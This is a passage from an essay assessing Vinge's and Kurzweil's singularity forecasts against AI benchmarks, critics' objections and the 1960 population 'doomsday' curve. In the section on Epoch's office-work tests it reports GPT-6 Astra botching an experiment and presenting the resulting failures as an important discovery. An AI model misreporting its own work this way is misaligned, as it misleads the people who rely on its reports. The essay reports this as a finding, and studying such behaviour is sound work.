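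Vinge argued mainly from hardware. Computers had improved at a steady pace for decades, and he expected this to continue until they had as much raw power as a human brain. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before then. He also expected developing the software to be "a tricky process", so the machines would probably arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. But once people could build a mind equal to their own, he had little doubt that they would soon build a better one.

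Vinge did not explain how he got from this trend to 2005 and 2030. His dates resemble the majority opinion at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. If the hardware came at the end of that range, there would be no time to develop the software by 2030, so Vinge must have expected the hardware well before then.

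Vinge added these dates to make his thirty-year deadline less ambiguous, but he made two different predictions for it. In the abstract he predicted the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence, and in the body of the paper he predicted its creation. The second prediction failed in March 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, was well short of the best people at most intellectual work. The first is harder to judge, because if someone builds a superhuman machine by 2030 with the chips and methods of the early 2020s, a generous reader could say that the means existed in time.

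### Four routes

Vinge saw four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build an AI that has it. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to their computers that they counted as superhumanly intelligent themselves. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the brain.

Having several routes made him more confident, since any one of them would be enough. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But the first three all depended on better hardware, and in a 2003 note published with the reprinted paper in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he wrote that the biological route does too, though indirectly. If the four routes tend to succeed or fail together, their combined chance might be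 little more than the 30% chance of one.

Vinge thought that networks and close links between people and computers were probably a much easier way to reach the singularity than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought the internet might bring about the singularity first.

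AI has advanced much further than the other three routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed. Teams of people and computers beat computers alone at chess for some years, but the programs became so strong that a human partner added little. There is no testable sign that a computer network has "woken up", Vinge's phrase for becoming superhumanly intelligent. The internet helped AI advance in a way Vinge had not described, by supplying most of the text used to train today's systems.

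### If the singularity never came

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single nerve cells did far more computing than most experts believed. In that case, the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak, and at one doubling every 18 months they would need about 50 years to catch up. Vinge doubted that the trend would last that long. He expected that in the early 2000s chip designs would become too complicated for people to improve without more intelligent machines, and hardware progress would level off. The world would have very powerful computers that never woke up. It would seem like a golden age, but progress would end.

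In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that he had missed the strongest argument against the singularity. Engineers might get all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He expressed this as a half-joking law, in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware:

S = k log H,

where S is the effectiveness of the software, H is the power of the hardware and k is a constant. Each tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same fixed amount to S. Hardware that grows exponentially would produce only steady gains in software, and there would be no runaway. Programmers would spend their time looking after programs that were hundreds of years old.

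He still considered the 2005 to 2030 window reasonable, and he named two trends to watch: progress with large software projects, and the use of ideas from biology in highly parallel computers. The breakthrough came from the second, with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of being programmed line by line. Hardware ran into trouble roughly when Vinge said it might, as the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip, which suited neural networks well.

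### Nordmann's objections

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Since his birth in 1956, he had seen little as important except computers and the birth-control pill. This is a fair objection to the claim that all technology is speeding up, but a weaker one to Vinge's forecast, which required only that computers keep improving.

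Nordmann also objected that believers extended curves without asking what might stop them. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had held partly because chip companies planned their research spending around it, and those companies knew it would eventually meet physical limits.

One of his examples can now be checked. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 sending text this way would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that sending the bits took intense concentration, and that making it easy would require much more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

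Nordmann was right about 2020, but in 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. Neural networks had learned from recordings how brain signals correspond to words, without the detailed theory of thought that he considered necessary.

He was wrong about medicine even in 2008, when he wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke were continuing "practically unabated". The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a third by the early 2020s. The death rate from stroke had been falling for decades. These gains were slow, however, and don't show the acceleration he was disputing.

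### Sterling's objections

The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling was blunter, writing in a 2013 essay for the website Edge, twenty years after Vinge's paper, that the singularity was "just not happening". He argued that it had no business model and that no powerful group wanted one. Google had just hired Ray Kurzweil, but Sterling said that it was a commercial company and would never pay for the end of the human era. He added that hardware was not accelerating out of control and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s.

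Much of this is now out of date. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders had set out to build general AI, and Google now sells one of the leading families of AI models. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that customers send to its Claude Fable 5.2 model and $40 per million that the model generates, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

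AI hardware is growing quickly too. The research group Epoch AI has tracked the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the growth in these additions at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Much of this growth comes from buying more chips, so it is not quite the trend that Vinge extended. Most of the largest AI models now run in cloud data centres, although Sterling also contrasted the cloud of 2013 with the 1990s dream of minds running on machines.

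Nobody can check his remark about self-awareness, because there is no accepted test for it. He may also be right that no company wants to end the human era, but Vinge's argument did not require anyone to want that. Vinge expected economic and military competition to make each advance in automation so attractive that people would keep automating even if every government feared the result.

### Superhuman results in mathematics

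The best evidence that Vinge's forecast is on course comes from mathematics. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a paper otherwise about AI's mistakes, also mentions a computer-checked version of a more general form.

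OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest known puzzles exactly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction.

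On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The question concerns two similar-looking quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A computer can find the determinant fairly quickly even for a large table. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, because the number of steps grows too fast as the table gets bigger.

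The same general-purpose models that do advanced mathematics also write software, answer legal questions and play games they were not built for, whereas the earlier programs that beat people at chess could only play chess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their games at its basic difficulty.

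### Ordinary professional work

AI does less well at everyday office work. Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's jobs, an idea it explained in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The researchers give models tasks that employees regularly do, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article, and grade the results against the checklist they would use for an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

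In October 2026 Epoch gave 11 such tasks to six models, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all the work in the test if an employee had submitted it. They had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first attempt.

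A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in a few weeks. But the models still had serious faults for a researcher. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people.

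*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on many other kinds of paid work, using 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent succeeds on a project if people judge its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

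The best model still fails on more than half of the projects. The ratio of successes to failures rose about 27-fold in a year, from 2.5 ÷ 97.5 to 41.3 ÷ 58.7, and another 27-fold rise would take the score to 95% by the end of 2027. If the other two models' 21% is used in place of 41.3%, the same method gives about 73%. Nordmann's warning applies to both extrapolations, since the projects that every agent still fails on are probably the hardest ones.

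### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether models can answer simple questions every time. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that seemed easy for people but that at least one of a panel of AI models got wrong. They gave each question to four people and kept it only if at least three answered correctly. After further checks they had 136 questions, and they added three close variants of each to make 544.

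Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets a question and all its variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers one of the four versions correctly cᵢ times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

C(cᵢ, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The researchers multiply the four chances together. Suppose a model gets three versions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, but its score for that group is 5 ÷ 15, or one-third.

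The five leading models gave correct answers 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in Epoch's test of office work, got 93.4% and 73.7%.

These results are weaker evidence against Vinge than they look. The people who tried the 136 original questions were right 90.8% of the time, so 12 of the 18 models did better than the average person on a single try. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row. If mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would do so only about 21% of the time. The selection also favoured people, because the researchers chose questions that some model had failed and dropped those that too many people had failed.

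The exam is more useful for showing where the models go wrong. Mistakes in looking at pictures accounted for 73% of their wrong answers, and more thinking time did little to prevent them. When the researchers reduced one Google model's thinking time, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 points on vision. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak.

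### Why "greater than human" is hard to date

Machines improve unevenly, passing people at one ability after another over many years. Observers may therefore disagree about when machines surpass people, and Vinge's forecast can be early, on course or unfulfilled, depending on which abilities count.

| Possible meaning of "greater than human" | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better than anyone at one kind of thinking | Met in chess in 1997, eight years before the window opened |
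| Better than the best specialists at original work in a field | Met in parts of mathematics |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer | Close, but not met in Epoch's test |
| Better than anyone at all intellectual work | Not met |

The third meaning comes from *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* by the business professor Mollick (2026), who used it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). He called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. It rebuilt a famously difficult 1941 literature course as a website, which he thought would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after it was pointed out, but identified none of them itself.

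The last meaning is close to Good's, and it makes the date depend on whatever machines learn most slowly. An AI could transform physics and still fail to meet this definition because it miscounts keys on a ring. It might be far ahead of people in most sciences for years before it could count them reliably.

High test scores cannot settle the question either. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test, yet he did not think the singularity had happened. Lemire (2015), in *Revisiting Vernor Vinge's “predictions” for 2025*, complained that the singularity was so loosely defined that people could claim to be living through it already.

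A better test is Vinge's own expectation that greater-than-human intelligence would come to drive progress and make it much faster. That depends far more on choosing a good problem, designing an experiment and noticing a mistake in it than on counting coffee mugs, and Epoch found that the models did those three things badly.

### What would have to happen by the end of 2030

For Vinge to be right, somebody must create an intelligence by the end of 2030 that is better than people at the work that produces new science and technology. Any of his four routes would count, though only AI looks likely to arrive in time. An AI would have to outdo the best human researchers in most fields, including those where a computer can't quickly check an answer the way it can check a proof, and do so without people to choose its problems and catch its mistakes. Passing Epoch's test and doing nearly all the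 freelance projects would not be enough, because both compare machines with ordinary professionals.

This is a lot to achieve in four years, but AI has recently improved fast enough to make it possible. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to get AI to do his job in an earlier version of the test. It failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Even if he is right, doing one researcher's tasks is some way from surpassing the best researchers in most fields.

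Vinge's dates apply to the creation of superhuman intelligence, so his forecast could come true by 2030 without visibly explosive progress. In 2003 he distinguished two ways the change might follow. In a "hard takeoff", superhuman machines would take control within a few hundred hours, and everyone would know that the forecast had come true. A "soft takeoff" would last decades, perhaps more than a century, so people might still disagree in 2031 about whether the intelligence he predicted existed.

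## Ray Kurzweil's dated forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil gave single years and said in detail what people would be doing in them, whereas Vinge gave a 25-year window. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045. Now that 2009 and 2019 have passed, several people have assessed his forecasts for those years.

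### Reading a date off a price curve

Kurzweil starts from price-performance, the amount of computation one dollar buys. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) traces its growth back to the machines that counted the 1890 US census. Five technologies have sustained that growth, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, each taking over as the previous one neared its limits. He claims that wars and depressions did not disturb the growth and that its rate has been rising.

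To turn the curve into a date, he needed to know how much computation a brain does. The 1999 book multiplies 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 quadrillion calculations a second. In 1997, $2,000 worth of specialised chips could do about 2 billion calculations a second. Kurzweil expected the speed available at that price to double every year. After 23 doublings, in 2020, it would be about 8 million times greater and roughly equal to a brain's. In his forecast for 2019, a $1,000 computer has this power.

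The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar calculation in a 1998 article but started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so copying a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by that ratio and rounded up to 100 trillion instructions a second, 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

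Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card is a fair test because its list price when it went on sale in January 2025 was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1999 money. The card performs about 105 trillion operations a second in ordinary arithmetic, and about 1.7 quadrillion in the very rough arithmetic, with four binary digits per number, that some AI programs can use.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | The card in ordinary arithmetic | The card in rough arithmetic |
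|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | Just fast enough | 17 times as fast |
| From Good's figures, 1965 | 5 quadrillion | 48 times too slow | 3 times too slow |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20 quadrillion | 190 times too slow | 12 times too slow |
| Kurzweil, 2005, for simulating every nerve cell | 10 quintillion | 95,000 times too slow | 6,000 times too slow |

Judged by each man's own estimate of the brain's computing power, Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore on time and Kurzweil's was late. Kurzweil expected a doubling every 12 months, but going from 2 billion operations in 1997 to 105 trillion in 2025 took about 16 doublings, or one every 21 months. At that rate, his 23 doublings end around 2038. If the card uses rough arithmetic, they end around 2030. The list price also understates the cost, because shops have often charged more and a buyer still needs a computer to put the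 card in.

Kurzweil never thought hardware was enough. According to AI Impacts, he expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the amount of brain-scanning data was doubling about once a year and models of the brain followed close behind. Instead, people built neural networks that learned from text and pictures, and they didn't need a working model of the brain to do it. The price of a personal computer also mattered less than he thought, because people use AI models over a network and share the computers that run them.

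### How raters scored 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the 1999 book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and claimed an accuracy of 86%.

Others found far fewer correct forecasts. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a website for volunteers. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts, with 34 volunteers who made more than 3,000 judgements. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's forecasts from Wikipedia, after noticing that an admirer had cited the same list in support of the 86% figure.

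| Who scored it | Forecasts for | Statements | Wholly or mostly true | Wholly or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |
| Dan Luu, 2022 | Various years | A Wikipedia list | 7% | Not comparable |

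Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned small music players to their blouses. He marked "most portable computers will not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. A forecast that "X is common" can mean that most people have X or only that X is on sale somewhere, and Kurzweil usually chose the easier reading. He also argued that his dates stood for whole decades and that a forecast that came true a few years late was essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticizes the same looseness.

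Raters also divided the text differently. In one sentence, the book predicts that by 2009 intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel but local roads will still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the sentence scored 50% even though the only change it predicted was wrong. A rater who required every part to be right would score it zero. This difference in method can by itself produce a huge gap in scores. If 42% of single claims are true and they succeed or fail independently, a paragraph containing three of them is entirely right only 7% of the time (0.42³). Luu's figure happens to be 7% too, but he was marking a different list and had other complaints, such as Kurzweil's habit of rounding numbers up to fit his curves.

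Many of the 147 predictions depend on the same few trends, so they are not separate tests, and some were safe. For 2019, the prediction that volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. But most of the forecasts were specific enough to fail, and Armstrong thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment", which seems fair for the 2009 forecasts. The 2019 forecasts did worse. Every rater chose "false" for five of them, all of which described lifelike virtual presence, such as telephone calls with three-dimensional images or the sense of touching a distant person.

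Some readers think Kurzweil was right about the events and wrong only about the dates. His 2019 forecasts should then look accurate in 2029 if everything arrives ten years late, or in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expected. The software forecasts fit this idea best. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation had only just become good, while carbon nanotube computer chips were not expected any time soon.

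### Computing everywhere, over a network

Several of Kurzweil's forecasts concern the same future as the computer utility. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he took credit for predicting, in a book he wrote in the 1980s, a worldwide network of computers and information that anybody could use. He deserves the credit, although McCarthy and others had described something similar much earlier. According to Marcott's *Prediction*, Kurzweil told the TED conference in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to build into everyday things.

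| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A worldwide network that anyone can use | 1990s | On time, with the web |
| Most books, music and videos sold without a physical object | 2009 | In the US, music in 2011 and films around 2016; printed books still outsell electronic ones |
| Idle computers on the internet pooled into a supercomputer that matches a brain | 2009 | The largest volunteer network reached a quarter of Kurzweil's figure in 2009 and far exceeded it in 2020 |
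| Computers too small to notice, built into clothes, walls and furniture | 2010, then 2019 | Not by either date |
| Electronic memory in place of all spinning disks | 2019 | True of phones and most laptops, but not of data centres |
| Most teaching and most meetings held at a distance | 2019 | False in 2019, true for part of 2020 |

Kurzweil predicted what would travel over the network better than he predicted the devices people would use. People wanted invisible computers less than he expected, and bought devices with bright screens that they look at all day. The last row shows why the forecasts should be scored with caution. Remote teaching and meetings had been possible for years, but they became normal within weeks because of the 2020 pandemic, which no price curve could have predicted. Kurzweil also predicted little about who would own the servers, so his forecasts cannot settle whether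 Carr or Hurd was right.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

For 2029, Kurzweil predicted machines with human-level intelligence, and in 2002 he bet Kapor on it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, and the winner's share goes to charity. Kapor argued that human thought depends so much on having a body, feelings and a personal history that a machine could not fake it under skilled questioning.

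Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges exchange text messages with one computer and three people, spending two hours with each, so that a full trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Both the people and the computer may lie about their lives, which removes part of Kapor's difficulty. The computer must then pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
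- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

Counting the possible rankings shows that a computer would pass the second test, the ranking, only 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time, if the judges couldn't tell it from the people and ranked everyone at random. Each session includes at least three trials, but the rules include no method for combining the results. Over three trials, such a computer would pass the ranking in all three only 18% of the time, and in at least one 92% of the time. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third will have to choose a method, and its choice could decide the bet.

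Turing had predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that people often mistake this forecast for his definition of passing his test.

Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike character, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They picked GPT-4o, a baseline, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026)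 reports that the study appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026 and that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

A five-minute test can prove little, since ELIZA, which understands nothing, scored 23%, only seven points short of the 30% that Turing's forecast required. *Learning to Play* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the test rewards deception and penalises a machine for seeming inhumanly clever. In 1991 a program won the first Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, partly by imitating typing errors.

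Later experiments extend the result but do not meet the conditions of the bet. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran 36 games in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, no better than guessing. Speech is harder for machines, and human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified recorded conversations correctly 73% of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 72,191 short tests on tasks such as conversation, word association and describing pictures. The title describes the gap only as narrowing.

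Two hours with a judge picked by a committee is a much harder test than five minutes with a volunteer. A judge can return to an earlier answer, ask for the same story twice or set a puzzle that people find easy. But the interviews use only text, so the weakness with pictures that Kelly and colleagues found would not matter. Kurzweil has not tried to claim an early win. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled some judges in 2014, he rejected the result and expected a long run of dubious claims. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put his chance of winning at 85%.

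Kurzweil will probably win the bet if the committee holds the test, but winning would not make every version of his 2029 forecast true. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do", which includes plumbing, nursing and running a company. Three years is very little time for all of that. When he made the bet, it was reasonable to think that a machine able to pass for human in conversation would have the rest of human intelligence too. Today's models talk like people but still fail many freelance projects, so one could pass the test without meeting the broader claim.

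### What he expects in 2045

Good and Vinge gave dates for the arrival of machines, or other minds, more intelligent than people. Kurzweil expects that to happen before the "singularity", a word he keeps for the later merging of people with their machines. In his 2005 book, the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of the day. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a version in which people multiply their own "effective intelligence a billion fold". Orf (2026), in an article reprinted by the Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije, reports that Kurzweil's 2024 book expects a millionfold increase, through tiny robots that enter the brain's blood vessels and connect it to computers.

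Kurzweil has held to 2029 since 1999 and to 2045 since 2005. He supports both dates with the price curve and a chart of accelerating milestones in evolution and history. He has been less consistent about the size of the change, which he has put at both a millionfold and a billionfold.

The forecast also covers more than intelligence. In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that illness, hunger, poverty and pollution would disappear and people would live as long as they chose, and that such a world was in essence the singularity. His date for the medical part has slipped. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, and Orf quotes him as expecting it in the early 2030s. American life expectancy at birth rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 79.0 in 2024, or about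 five weeks a year.

### John Quiggin's criticism

When Kurzweil's book came out in 2005, the Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *Singularity draft review* (2005) that people who work with computers see very fast progress and forget that it has slowed to a crawl almost everywhere else. His copy of the book, posted from America by the publisher, took six weeks to arrive, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time. He added that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, that biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill, and that nanotechnology had produced mostly publicity.

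Quiggin took the falling price of computing seriously, but thought its effect depended on the elasticity of demand, or how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is e, halving the price multiplies the quantity bought by 2ᵉ and total spending by 2ᵉ⁻¹. With an elasticity of 1.5, ten halvings multiply spending on computing by 32, and computing comes to dominate the economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending falls to a thirty-second of its original level, and computing becomes nearly free while the rest of the economy goes on as before. Computing's share of the economy stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. In 2005 he estimated the elasticity at a little above 1.

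Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that likened superhuman AI to fusion power as always being twenty years away. That comparison does not fit Kurzweil, whose singularity was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away now. A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin applied the argument to the AI boom. He thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and have little effect on others, in which case investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres, but he said no one could be sure.

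Kurzweil usually replies that his law covers only information technologies, and that other fields speed up once they become information technologies. Medicine, he says, has done so since scientists learned to read the genome. This reply can excuse any failure, because he can say that a slow field has not yet become an information technology. The evidence from medicine is mixed. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to well under $1,000 today, a faster improvement than that of computer chips. Vaccines based on genetic code saved millions of lives in the pandemic, which weakens Quiggin's complaint about biotechnology. But American life expectancy has risen by only about two years since 2001.

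A better reply is that slow progress under human researchers is little evidence of how fast progress will be once machines do the research. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is about what machines can do, so it could come true even if transport and medicine had made no progress by then. The reply is weaker for 2045, because safe robots in the bloodstream need years of trials on living people. Neither cheaper computing nor a cleverer designer can quickly show what an implant does to a brain over ten years.

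## Singularity dates read off growth curves

Kurzweil could not get a date from his price curve alone, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size, reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-known date calculated this way is 13 November 2026.

### The 1960 population forecast

In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They did not discuss thinking machines, but later writers on the singularity borrowed their mathematics.

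Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three coauthors thought people might be an exception because they can communicate and cooperate. In game theory terms, a species that cooperates closely enough is like a single player against nature, and it may play better as it gets larger. Its percentage growth rate would then rise with its population.

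To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copied from others. Their fitted curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

The exact day was partly a joke. The fitted date was 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

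### How a curve reaches infinity in a finite time

Suppose a population of 1 million grows by 1% a year, and its growth rate is proportional to its size. At 2 million it grows by 2% a year, and at 4 million by 4%. The number of people it adds each year is its size multiplied by its growth rate, so it is proportional to the square of the size:

dN/dt = aN²,

where N is the population, t is the time in years and a is a constant. The easiest way to solve this is to look at 1/N, which changes at the rate

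d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −a.

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and must reach zero at some definite date, T. Before then, 1/N = a(T − t). Turning this upside down and writing C for 1/a gives

N = C/(T − t).

As t approaches T, N grows without limit. The population doubles whenever the time left before T halves. In the example, the population is 1 million when 100 years are left. It reaches 2 million after 50 years, 4 million after another 25 and 8 million after another 12½. All its later doublings happen in the last 12½ years.

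Von Foerster and his students did not assume that the growth rate was exactly proportional to size. They let the data determine the power, and their formula was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The power came out at 0.99, almost the same as in the simple case. For the year 2000, the time left is 26.87 years. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.99 gives 26.0, and dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives a population of 6.9 billion.

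| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | About 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the date were 5.5 years later, in 2032, the formula would still give about 33 billion people in November 2026, four times the actual number.

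### Why population left the curve

The formula predicted population well for about thirty years. According to bdnews24.com's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), it was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the failure to around 1993, when the actual population began to fall below its predictions. But the formula had been about 11% too low in 1970, and it matched closely in the early 1990s partly by luck, because its curve was passing from too low to too high.

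The population growth rate departed from the formula earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1980, when under the formula it should have been 2.1% and still rising.

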